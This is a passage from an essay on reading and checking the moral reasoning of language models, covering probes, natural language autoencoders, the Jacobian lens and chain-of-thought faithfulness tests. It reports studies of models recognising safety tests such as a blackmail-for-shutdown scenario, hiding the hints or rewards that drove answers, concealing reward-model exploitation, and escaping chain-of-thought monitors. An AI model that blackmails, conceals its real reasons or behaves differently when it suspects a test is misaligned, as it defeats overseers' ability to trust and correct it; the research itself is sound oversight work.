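The error is measured by KL divergence, which is 0 when the predicted shares exactly match the scoring model's. The probes reduced it by 22.2% in Llama and 16.8% in Qwen compared with the baseline, so the activations contain some information about moral theories. However, the points describe the text of a step, and the activation comes from the end of that text. The probes could therefore be detecting traces of words the model had just written, such as "duty" or "harm", whether or not those words affected the verdict.

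The steering results are inconclusive. Huang and colleagues took the average difference in activations between consistent answers and answers that switched theory, and added it while the models wrote. The accuracy advantage of consistent answers grew from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points in Qwen but fell from 1.3 to −0.2 in Llama. The steered models also ran at lower numerical precision than the unsteered ones, which could account for part of the change.

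The best layers for reading also differed from the best layers for steering. The steering estimates in the table are rough, because Huang and colleagues changed stored activations without running the rest of the network. But they give a developer no reason to assume that the layer where a probe works best is the right place to correct the model.

Huang and colleagues also tested how easily the models gave way to argument by challenging 40 answers with appeals to consequences, authority and emotion. The models changed position in 88.3% of attempts on answers that had switched theory and 68.3% on consistent ones. Both rates are high, and a model that gives way to a bad argument may also accept a bad correction.

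### Translating activations into sentences

A probe can find only the concepts that somebody thought to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describe a method without this restriction in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026).

A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser takes an activation and produces a description in English of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor takes only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

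L = E ‖h − AR(AV(h))‖²

Here h is the activation, AV is the verbaliser and AR is the reconstructor.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first ask Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise text by imagining what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point, and fine-tune both copies on the summaries. They then train the verbaliser with reinforcement learning, rewarding it more when the reconstruction is closer to the original activation, while the reconstructor learns to predict the activation from the description. A penalty for departing from the verbaliser's earlier style helps keep the descriptions readable, but the training objective does not require them to be true. By the end of training, the reconstructions capture 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

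The team used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one safety test, the model plays an assistant that learns that an engineer called Kyle is going to shut it down and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the model gave an ethical justification, and its visible reasoning never mentioned a test. But the verbaliser's output included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

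A critic who read only the justification would have found nothing to correct. If the model refrained from blackmail because it had recognised a test, it might act differently in a situation it takes to be real. But the readout alone doesn't show that this was the reason. Someone who suspects that a wallet on the pavement is part of a prank may still hand it in because it isn't theirs.

To find out how common such cases were, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined 16 evaluations. Seven tested whether the model behaves as intended, and nine tested its abilities. They picked 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as test-aware if the description for any of them referred to a test. More than 5% of responses were test-aware on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026)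 gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions in coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. In real conversations the rate was below 1%.

These rates are useful for comparing evaluations, but they don't measure how often the model believed it was in a test. A single false description is enough for a response to be counted, and checking only 50 tokens can easily miss a suspicion in a long response. On the blackmail test, the model wrote about its suspicion more often than the autoencoder detected it.

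Since nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly, the team checked whether the rates moved as expected. They rose when the researchers steered the activations towards awareness of a test and fell when they steered the other way. They stayed level or fell when Claude rewrote the prompts to look more realistic. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, reply that the rates would move in the same way if the activations encoded only that a prompt looks artificial or has the format of a benchmark.

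Another experiment comes closer to identifying an operative reason. Opus 4.6 received a prompt for a random odd number that also contained a line of code rewarding even ones. The model almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the reward appeared in the descriptions of its activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised, converted the original and edited versions into activations with the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often. So the state that the verbaliser described as a reward did affect the answer, at least in this setting. However, the preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt and apparently didn't occur through Anthropic's public interface.

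The method can also help when many faults have one cause. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the program that scored its answers and to conceal this. As a result, the model put chocolate into recipes. A critic who objected to the chocolate would correct only one of dozens of symptoms. An automated investigator with the autoencoder found the common cause in only 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data, but investigators with other tools succeeded less than 3% of the time.

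### Why a false description can pass

The verbaliser often invents details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The Decoder reports that the descriptions are right about general topics roughly 64% of the time, but about specific quotes or numbers only 24% of the time. Readers can check these claims against the passage, but they can't check claims about what the model intends that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading the descriptions for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, and confirming them by other methods. They also found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training.

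Šekrst and Geld argue that the training objective is the problem, because a sentence can identify an activation without explaining what it does. Suppose a description reads, "This is about a broken promise to a friend, and the model condemns it because friends deserve loyalty." If the first half is enough for the reconstructor to recover the activation, the second half could give the wrong reason without making the reconstruction worse.

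Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used the reconstructor of one publicly released autoencoder to test whether the right description came closest to an activation. The right description came closer than descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It came closer than a version of itself with one false claim only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With only 35 such cases and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, that result is hard to distinguish from guessing. The false claims were all about the content of the conversation, which should be easier to get right than claims about motives.

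Better training can reduce some of these errors. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built autoencoders for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Rewarding true claims about the text and penalising false ones near the end of training made the descriptions substantially more accurate.

Bazzani and Mossing had less success identifying what caused an answer, which matters more to a moral critic. They showed the model 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct option, followed by one with the square beside a wrong option. If the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square and ran it again to see whether the answer changed. Another language model then tried to judge from the verbaliser's description whether the square had influenced the answer. Its judgements stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 rounds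 of training, and none of the changes to the autoencoder made much difference. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. If so, even an accurate description of the activations might not identify what caused the answer.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides evidence against another suspicion among sceptics, that the verbaliser merely rewrites the text around the activation. The paper describes tests on three versions of a model, each fine-tuned to conceal a different word. The same input text led to three different answers, so the verbaliser must have been using something besides the text.

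After correcting a model by fine-tuning, people would need to read its activations again. According to *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an autoencoder still works on lightly fine-tuned copies of its original model, although the reconstructions are noticeably worse for the largest model tested. This would save developers from training a new autoencoder after every correction.

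### Words the model is ready to use

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published another way to put activations into words, one that needs no verbaliser. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text.

For each layer, the researchers measure how a small change in the activation would affect the final layer at the same token and at later ones. They average these effects over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix, J. To read an activation h, they multiply it by J and apply the model's usual last step, which gives every token in its vocabulary a score:

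softmax(W × norm(Jh))

Here norm rescales the numbers, and W is the matrix the model normally uses to turn its final activation into scores for words. Averaging over many prompts separates what the activation generally makes the model likely to say from its effect in one particular context.

In safety tests, the lens showed words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" that did not appear in the model's output. It also showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised a test. When Gurnee and colleagues removed these representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously in ways it had not before. This provides evidence connecting the recognition of a test to the model's behaviour, which the readout in the blackmail case did not.

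They also trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved in the same situations even without an interruption. After this training, words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the readout, and most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers removed the corresponding representations. In this case, the concepts the model was ready to talk about also affected its behaviour.

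The basic lens can show only concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the network. A critic who sees "friend", "lie" and "honest" in the lens's output still doesn't know whether the model treats friendship as an excuse for lying or as a reason to be honest. Shapley values have the same limitation, since neither method shows how the concepts relate to each other.

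### Asking the model

The simplest way to get an explanation in full sentences is to ask the model for its reasons. It can write them before its answer, as a chain of thought, or afterwards, as a post-hoc explanation.

Suppose someone asks a model whether a nurse may look up a colleague's medical file. The model might write that the colleague hasn't consented and that curiosity doesn't justify invading her privacy, and then answer no. Or it might answer no and give the same reasons only when asked why. The reasons can influence the answer only in the first case, where they are part of the text from which the model produces it. Reasons given afterward may still correctly describe what produced the answer.

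Developers can encourage a chain of thought with worked examples. In *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents*, Vijayaraghavan and Badea (2023) describe how a large model responds with reasoning steps similar to those in its prompt. They also mention a version by Jin and colleagues in which the model works out when breaking a moral rule is acceptable and gives its reason.

Either kind of explanation gives a critic something to respond to. The critic can agree that privacy matters but point out that the nurse needs to know the unconscious colleague's allergies. It would be hard to raise that objection to a score for the word "nurse" or a position in a list of 8,192 numbers.

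But the explanation may be false. Šekrst and Geld note that training rewards a chain of thought for the answer it leads to, whether or not the text describes how the model got there, and in experiments some models have followed a hint without mentioning it.

People also give reasons that cannot be true. Šekrst and Geld recount an experiment by the psychologist Petter Johansson and colleagues, who asked participants to choose the more attractive of two faces. On some trials, the researchers secretly swapped the photographs before asking for a reason. Many participants didn't notice and explained why they had preferred the face they had rejected. The researchers knew these explanations were false because they had recorded the original choice. Someone reading a model's explanation can see the model's answer but has no comparable record of what led to it.

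### How much explanation a moral machine needs

Vijayaraghavan and Badea argue that different moral machines need different amounts of explanation. They arrange the possibilities in a loose order, according to how hard they are to build:

1. A black box offers no view of its reasoning.
2. A black box with post-hoc explanations has another method to account for its outputs.
3. A system with algorithmic transparency comes with a formal understanding of how it learns or limits on how it can behave.
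4. A decomposable system gives an intuitive, step-by-step explanation of each major decision.

They then recommend a minimum for several kinds of agent. The last column compares these minimums with current methods.

| Agent | Recommended minimum | How close current methods come |
|---|---|---|
| Black box with a narrow task | Explanations or sequences of decisions that are consistent across important groups of people | Attribution or an autoencoder can supply explanations, but developers still have to test their consistency |
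| Agent with a single purpose | Guarantees about its behaviour, as logical rules or probabilistic limits | A shield like the one in Dargasz's agent can enforce rules if the agent recognises the relevant facts |
| Group of agents | Guarantees for each agent, combined into limits for the group | Explanations of single models do not provide these limits |
| General-purpose agent | Guarantees about behaviour and explanations during processing | A chain of thought has the right form but may not describe the process |

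A language model that gives moral advice on any subject falls into the last row, and current methods don't meet that row's minimum. Shapley values, probes and autoencoders explain a black box from outside. Vijayaraghavan and Badea see chain-of-thought prompting as a step towards decomposability, but written steps make a system decomposable only if the system actually works through them. Dargasz's agent comes closer, since people can read the rules it follows, although its neural networks remain black boxes.

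They also advise against agents that learn morality only from data, because these are more likely to learn bad principles and misapply them in new situations. This objection would apply to Delphi even if it came with perfect explanations. For other agents, they want both users and developers to be able to read the reasoning in ordinary language and change it. They point out that companies can currently tolerate some bad individual decisions as long as the average is good, and that the people affected have little means of objecting.

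Vijayaraghavan and Badea acknowledge that their recommendations rest on limited evidence and will need revision. A revised version could consider whether an explanation is true. Their current order reflects how hard a system is to build, so a fluent chain of thought can look like an advance on a post-hoc readout. Yet if researchers have changed the activation behind a readout and seen the answer change as predicted, the readout gives a critic better grounds for a correction than an untested chain of thought does.

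## Checking that the stated reason is the one that operated

If a stated reason played no part in a verdict, arguing against it may change only the wording of the next explanation. Suppose a housing association asks a language model to judge complaints between neighbours. A man promised to feed a neighbour's dog and never turned up. The model judges that he acted wrongly and gives as its reason that he could have phoned. A critic answers that his phone was broken. The model accepts this and writes that he should have asked a friend to go. She answers that he has no friends nearby, and the model gives a third reason for the same verdict.

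A remark in the complaint that the man has a foreign accent tipped the verdict. The critic has won every argument, but the model will treat the next man with an accent the same way. She may also stop looking for the fault, because the explanations keep getting better.

### Changing one detail

The critic could have found the problem with a simple test:

1. Choose a detail that should make no moral difference, and write two versions of the case that differ only in that detail.
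2. Run the model on both versions and compare the verdicts.
3. If the verdict changes, read the explanation for the version that contains the detail and check whether it names the detail as a reason.
4. Repeat this for many cases, and divide the number of explanations that name the detail by the number of verdicts that changed. The result is the disclosure rate.

Say she does this with 200 complaints. When she adds the accent, 40 verdicts change from acceptable to wrong, and the explanation mentions the accent in 10 of them, a disclosure rate of 25%. In the other 30 cases, she would have read a reason that left out the factor that changed the verdict.

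She has to allow for chance, because many models' outputs are partly random and the same text can get different verdicts. If she runs the version without the accent twice and 16 verdicts also change from acceptable to wrong, then about 16 of the 40 changes may have nothing to do with the accent. If all 10 mentions are among the other 24, the disclosure rate is 42%.

She also has to look at the 160 complaints in which the accent didn't affect the verdict. If 40 of those explanations also mention the accent, the model mentions it 25% of the time whether or not it matters, and she can't infer from a mention what produced the verdict.

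She can also start the test from the stated reason. If the model condemns the man on the grounds that he could have phoned, she can write a version in which he has no phone. If the verdict stays the same, the phone may have been irrelevant, or the verdict may have had two reasons that were each enough on their own, for example that he could have phoned and that the dog went hungry. To find out, she would have to remove each reason separately and then both together.

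The test can find only the details that somebody thinks to change, although a readout from a natural language autoencoder might suggest some to try. It can also miss a detail that pushes the model towards a verdict without changing which verdict it gives. To catch such a detail, she can compare the probabilities the model gives to each verdict before and after changing it.

### Hints in quiz questions

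Most experiments of this kind use multiple-choice questions instead of moral cases, and the added detail is a hint about the answer. In one experiment, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) gave models worked examples in which the right answer always had the same letter. The models followed the pattern on new questions, but their chains of thought gave other reasons for the answer. Those models are long out of date, but later researchers adopted the method.

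In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic applied this method to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, two reasoning models trained to write long chains of thought before they answer. Some hints were fairly innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A, or a block of invented data about the question that included an answer. Others were more troubling. In one, the researchers told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system, gave it the answer, and left it to decide whether to use the information. Some hints pointed to the right answer and some to a wrong one.

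The researchers first checked that the models used the hints, then measured how often the chain of thought mentioned a hint the model had used. Averaged over all types of hint, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. For the more troubling types, which a supervisor would most want to know about, Claude's rate rose to 41% and R1's fell to 19%.

In this experiment, the chains of thought that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity was not a sign of an incomplete explanation. The models also tended to mention hints less often on harder questions.

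Anthropic's researchers then tried to raise the disclosure rate. They reasoned that a model that depends more on its written steps might reveal more in them. They therefore trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and programming problems, rewarding only correct results. The disclosure rate at first rose by 63% of its starting value on one set of questions and 41% on another. It then levelled off at 28% and 20%, despite much more training.

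In another experiment, they rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. It learned to do this in over 99% of cases, but in most test settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. It often wrote a false argument for the wrong answer instead. One question asked which of red meat, dietary fat, fish and obesity raises the risk of cancer, and the hint pointed to fish. The model wrote a long argument for fish and never mentioned the hint.

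A nutritionist who read this answer would correct the model's facts about fish. But the model would follow the next hint just as readily, because the reward depended only on which option it chose.

The researchers acknowledge that their setting was contrived. Real questions don't usually come with planted answers, and these were easy enough for the models to answer without written steps. Both models are several generations old. Newer models still follow such hints, though less often when the hint is wrong.

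### Left out or untrue?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, which appeared at the ACL conference on computational linguistics in July 2026, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that the hint studies confuse incomplete explanations with false ones. A network spreads its calculation over billions of numbers, and any account of it in sentences has to omit most of them. An explanation that omits a hint may therefore be incomplete rather than false.

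They repeated the hint test on three small models from the Llama and Gemma families. In at least 80% of cases where a hint changed the answer, their judge (another language model) found no mention of the hint in the explanation. They then ran two other tests on these explanations.

One test replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changes, the written steps were contributing to it. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one model with one type of hint. The other test changes the model's parameters to make it unlearn a single written step, then checks whether the answer it gives without a chain of thought changes. In half or more of the cases that could be tested, Llama-3.2-3B had at least one step whose unlearning changed the answer.

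These results show that the written steps often affect the answer. They don't show whether the hint affected the steps, so Zaman and Srivastava separated the two routes by which a hint could work. The direct route runs from the hint to the answer, and the indirect one runs from the hint to the written steps and from there to the answer. Let p(question, steps) be the probability the model gives to the hinted answer. Then, averaged over many questions:

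Direct effect = p(question with hint, original steps) − p(question without hint, original steps)

Indirect effect = p(question without hint, steps written with hint) − p(question without hint, original steps)

For example, the model might give option C a probability of 10% with its original steps and no hint. If adding the hint while keeping those steps raises the probability to 30%, the direct effect is 20 percentage points. If giving the model the steps it wrote with the hint, but not the hint itself, raises the probability from 10% to 40%, the indirect effect is 30 points.

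For the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the steps did not mention the professor. The indirect effect was also larger than the direct effect when black squares marked the suggested answer, but the direct effect was generally larger when the answer appeared in invented data about the question. In that case, much of the written argument may have had little influence on the answer. Results for larger models were mixed, and when the hint was in the data, Qwen3-32B's steps made the hinted answer less likely.

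The difference affects what the housing association's critic can achieve by correcting the model in words. The accent might lead the model to write "he could easily have phoned", and that sentence might then lead it to condemn the man. The stated reason would have operated, and the critic could change this verdict by rebutting it. However, the accent would still influence the model's reasoning in the next case, where it might prompt a sentence about something else. If the accent affects the verdict directly, the verdict may not change even if the model accepts her rebuttal. In both cases she has to find out about the accent before she can fix the fault, so an explanation that omits it can be as unhelpful to her as a false one.

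Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether models leave out hints because a single explanation can cover only some of the reasons for an answer. They generated 128 answers to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of several explanations would mention the hint. With 16 explanations and the professor hint, the chance was close to 90% for Gemma but below 50% for the two Llama models. For the other hints, generating more explanations barely raised the chance. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that models treat a person's recommendation as worth mentioning, perhaps because they tend to agree with users.

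If each explanation had the same independent chance of mentioning the hint, a chance of only about 13% would be enough to reach 90% in 16 attempts, so a critic who read one explanation would usually miss the hint. Anthropic found that the less open explanations were longer, which also counts against lack of room as the only reason for omitting the hint.

The judge was also inaccurate: only 36% of the mentions of the hint it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. The missed mentions make the models look less open than they were, while the false alarms may have inflated the results for 16 attempts, since each attempt is another chance for a false alarm. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the two tests of the written steps on explanations that contained none of the hint's words, and their findings held. The evidence that unmentioned hints can affect answers through the text is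 therefore stronger than the evidence that more attempts would get the models to mention them.

### Moral justifications and moral choices

Planted hints are easy to study with quiz questions because the answers are known. Moral questions give a model more freedom, because it can usually find a respectable principle for either side. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models' moral justifications match the choices they accompany.

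The researchers gave 13 models six dilemmas, including the trolley problem, a broken promise and a doctor who must decide whether to tell a patient the truth. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek R1 and several versions of Llama and Qwen. Each model answered every dilemma three times with no special guidance, three times when told to work step by step, and three times in the role of a moral philosopher. This produced more than 600 responses.

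Other language models then assigned each response to one of the six stages of moral development proposed by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. People at the lowest stages reason from punishment and self-interest, those at the middle stages from social expectations and rules, and those at the highest from abstract principles. One of the six dilemmas was Kohlberg's best known, in which Heinz cannot afford the drug that would save his dying wife. The table gives an invented reason against stealing the drug for each stage, along with the shares that Kasat and colleagues report for models and for people.

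| Stage | A reason for Heinz not to steal | Models | People (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | He would go to prison | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | He would lose more than he gained | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | His family would be ashamed of him | 3% | 15% |
| 4 | The law forbids theft, and society needs the law | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | Fair procedures protect everyone's rights, including the chemist's | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | No one may use another person merely as a means | 31% | 5% |

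The models' responses fell into the top two stages 86% of the time, compared with about 20% for people. Neither model size nor the type of instruction made much difference. The average stage was 5.20 with no special guidance and 5.61 when the model answered as a philosopher.

For most models, the stage of the justification was related to the choice. Kasat and colleagues measured this with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two classifications are unrelated and 1 when each perfectly predicts the other, and found a value of 0.61. But some models repeatedly gave Stage 5 or 6 justifications for choices that the researchers considered more typical of Stages 3 and 4. The researchers call this gap moral decoupling. It was widest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B and narrowest in DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B. Kasat and colleagues suggest that alignment training, which rewards answers that people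 approve of, has taught models to use the language of mature moral reasoning without doing the reasoning, which they call "moral ventriloquism".

The stage coding is too weak to support that conclusion. Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and the table shows that a person can refuse to steal at any stage. To find a mismatch, Kasat and colleagues have to assign a stage to the choice as well, but the choice alone does not determine one. Someone who refuses to steal the drug out of respect for the chemist's rights is not contradicting herself, even if most people who refuse are thinking of the law.

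Cramér's V measures association, not agreement. It would be 1 if every Stage 5 justification came with a Stage 3 choice and every Stage 6 justification with a Stage 4 choice, even though the stages never matched. The 0.61 therefore shows that justifications and choices vary together, but not that they fit.

Kasat and colleagues also acknowledge that a high score might reflect the overlap between alignment training and the scoring system, whatever the model's reasoning. Alignment training rewards talk of rights and universal principles, and such talk also defines Kohlberg's top stages. The researchers point to Qwen3-30B Coder, a programming model with less moral training, as a partial control and report that it scored lower than comparable general models. In their table, however, it averages 5.33, higher than six of the other 12 models, including the general-purpose Qwen3-32B at 5.00.

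The scores need checking against human raters, which Kasat and colleagues leave to future work. Their three judge models gave similar averages, between 5.35 and 5.47, but judges with similar averages can still disagree about individual responses.

Kasat and colleagues also found that each model stayed at nearly the same stage across all six dilemmas, which they interpret as a sign that models don't respond to the particular dilemma. But two responses at the same stage can contain quite different reasons. A person who consistently applied a principle of respect for others would also score at the same stage on a dilemma about theft and one about a broken promise.

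The study does show that models readily produce elevated moral language, so a critic shouldn't treat that language as a sign of what drove the verdict. Kasat and colleagues propose a more direct experiment, in which the answer that sounds most principled conflicts with the right action. A model that merely reproduces the language should tend to choose the principled-sounding answer.

### Using reasons that may be incomplete

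An incomplete explanation can still help people find faults. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that a chain of thought can be worth reading even if it leaves out some of the model's reasoning. Models that cheat on a task or follow a malicious instruction hidden in a web page often write openly that they are doing so, in phrases such as "Let's hack". OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that reading chains of thought could be far more effective than checking only actions and outputs.

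The neighbours' complaints show how this can be true even at a low disclosure rate. The accent changed 40 of the 200 verdicts, and the explanation named it in 10 of those. Suppose it also appears as a reason in two of the other 160 explanations. Then 10 of the 12 explanations that name the accent (83%) belong to verdicts that it changed. Naming the accent is therefore strong evidence of a fault, and the critic should investigate every such case. Of the 188 explanations that don't name it, 30 (16%) also belong to verdicts that it changed. That is only slightly below the 20% among all the complaints, so leaving the accent out is weak evidence that it had no effect.

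Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect a model to write down what matters. First, models tend to reason in text even when they don't need to. Second, a calculation with enough consecutive steps has to go through the text. Information passes upwards through a fixed number of layers each time a language model produces a token, and a result from a late layer can return to the early ones only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back.

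The argument from necessity is the stronger of the two, but it applies least to everyday moral verdicts. Delphi can judge that killing a bear to please a child is wrong without writing any steps, so a larger model can presumably judge a broken promise the same way. Its chain of thought may then be a matter of habit, and the accent can affect the verdict without being mentioned there. The argument may apply better to long plans, such as a scheme to mislead a supervisor over several days.

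Even for long reasoning, Korbak and colleagues claim only that some of it must appear in the text. The part that appears could look harmless while the rest stays in the activations. They also warn that training a model directly on how its reasoning looks, for example to remove offensive content, may make the text a poorer guide to how the model decides. This risk applies particularly to plans to correct a machine's stated reasons, because a better-sounding reason is the easiest thing to reward.

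Some researchers avoid the question of faithfulness and measure how useful the text is to a reader. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring legibility, which is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage, which is whether it contains the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. Another language model can estimate both with little compute. But the explanation about the phone could score well on both, because it is clear and a reader could go from "he could have phoned" to "he acted wrongly" without learning about the accent.

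The text may also become harder to rely on. OpenAI's researchers found that recent models increasingly solve hard problems without detailed written steps, according to the Russian business magazine Инк. OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model's reasoning. Reading the text can also mislead a checker. In a British simulation described in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a model that reviewed another model's actions missed 19% of violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning.

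### Whether people meet the same standard

People misreport their reasons too. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence for this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it could have had an effect, nearly everyone said no.

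Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often don't observe the causes of their choices. Instead, they explain their choices using common beliefs about why people choose things, such as that a shopper prefers stockings for their knit. Their explanation may be correct, but only because the common belief happens to fit the case. The people who defended a choice of photograph they had never made seem to have done something similar.

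This invites the objection that machine ethics applies a double standard by requiring a machine to prove that its reasons are real before anyone may criticise them. Parents, teachers and friends correct people every day on the basis of reasons that may be made up, and it often works. If a man says he forgot to phone because he was busy, his neighbour can tell him that being busy is no excuse without first checking that this was why he forgot.

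Part of the answer is that the man takes on a commitment when he agrees that being busy is no excuse. He may remember it the next time he is busy, feel embarrassed if he breaks it, and expect his neighbour to bring it up. Even if his account of the past was wrong, accepting the criticism gave him a reason to act differently. A model that writes "you're right, that is no excuse" may carry nothing over to the next conversation. If engineers could build a model whose later verdicts reliably followed the reasons it had accepted, the accuracy of its first explanation would matter less. They would have to test those later verdicts to show that they did follow the accepted reasons.

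When the stakes are high, people also want evidence that another person's stated reason is the one that operated, and they use the same test that the critic used on the model. Researchers who suspect employers of discrimination send out pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the replies. An employer who turned down one of the two may sincerely cite a lack of experience, but the researchers have good grounds to doubt that explanation if the same difference in replies recurs across many pairs.

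There are also good reasons to make that demand of machines more often. A prejudiced housing officer affects only the complaints she handles, and a colleague with other prejudices may decide differently. If every housing association in a country uses the same model, a prejudice in it against an accent affects people with that accent throughout the country. Testing the model is also much easier. An officer who reads two nearly identical complaints will notice the similarity and guess the purpose, but the association can run the model on each version separately, a thousand times if necessary, without one run affecting another.

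## Judging whether the reason is a good one

Suppose the housing association's critic has run her tests and found no sign that the accent affects the verdict. The model judged it wrong of the man not to turn up to feed the dog, on the grounds that he could have phoned, and its verdict changes when he has no phone. She still has to decide whether this is a good reason.

She can check whether the man had a working phone, but she also has to judge how much that fact counts against him. If he spent that evening with his dying mother, a reasonable neighbour would hardly blame him for not phoning, even though he could have. More tests on the model can't settle this, so she has to use her own moral judgement, which a well-written explanation may sway.

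### The same verdict on different grounds

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) show what an evaluation can miss if it looks only at verdicts and skips the reasons. They chose 500 short cases from the ETHICS collection. Three people from a pool of five annotators judged each case, and seven language models judged the same cases. In three of the five parts of the collection, people and models also picked their reasons from a fixed list. For everyday wrongdoing, for example, the list had ten principles, including harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping and respect.

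Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict in 88% to 89% of cases, and the annotators agreed with each other about as often. The models matched people's reasons less closely. Where people could choose several principles, Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap by dividing the number of principles both sides chose by the total number of different principles chosen. If a person picks harm and promise-keeping and a model picks harm and respect, they share one principle out of three, an overlap of 0.33.

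| Grounds | Two people | A person and a model | Two leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday wrongdoing: overlap in principles | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Excuses: overlap in principles | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |
| Excuses: same main objection or defence | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
| Fairness: same reason | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 |

The low overlap between the reasons people give and those models give is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reasons two people give don't overlap much more. Many acts are wrong for several reasons, and people pick different ones.

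The consistent direction of the differences is better evidence. In one example, someone asks a driver whether he is supposed to pay cash at the toll booth, and he answers, "No because I stole this car." All the annotators and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators classed it as irrelevant to the toll, while every model classed it as morally wrong. Across all the excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%), whereas the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time. The models also cited promise-keeping much less than people did. These percentages include the few excuses on which the verdicts differed, and the five annotators had similar Central European backgrounds.

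A critic who saw only the model's verdict on the toll booth would approve of it and learn nothing about how the model might judge other cases. Suppose the driver says he needn't pay because he is wearing a new hat. That excuse is also irrelevant, but nothing in the story is immoral, so a model that looks for immorality might accept it. If he says that he stole the car and that the booth has closed for the night, he has a good excuse for not paying there, but the same model might reject it because of the theft. Machidon and colleagues did not test such variations, so these errors are only a prediction.

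A more elaborate justification doesn't make a verdict more reliable either. Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Pull or Not to Pull?*, gave 14 models 27 versions of the trolley problem and compared their choices with millions of votes from an online game. Reasoning models gave more structured justifications but did not always agree more with the public. However, popular votes are a doubtful standard for moral judgement. In one version, the player can save five people by sacrificing himself. Most voters (62%) refused, while all the models chose the sacrifice, which may be the nobler answer but put them at no risk.

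### What a quality rating measures

Several research teams have asked people to rate moral explanations without saying who wrote them. For *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages about why an act was or wasn't wrong. The acts ranged from armed robbery to wearing a T-shirt at a funeral. A student had written one passage in each pair, and GPT-4 the other.

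Participants preferred GPT-4's passages on seven of ten qualities, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. They saw no reliable difference in compassion, emotion or bias. The preference was consistent but modest. On the combined score, the median participant chose GPT-4's passage 1.4 more times than the student's across the ten pairs.

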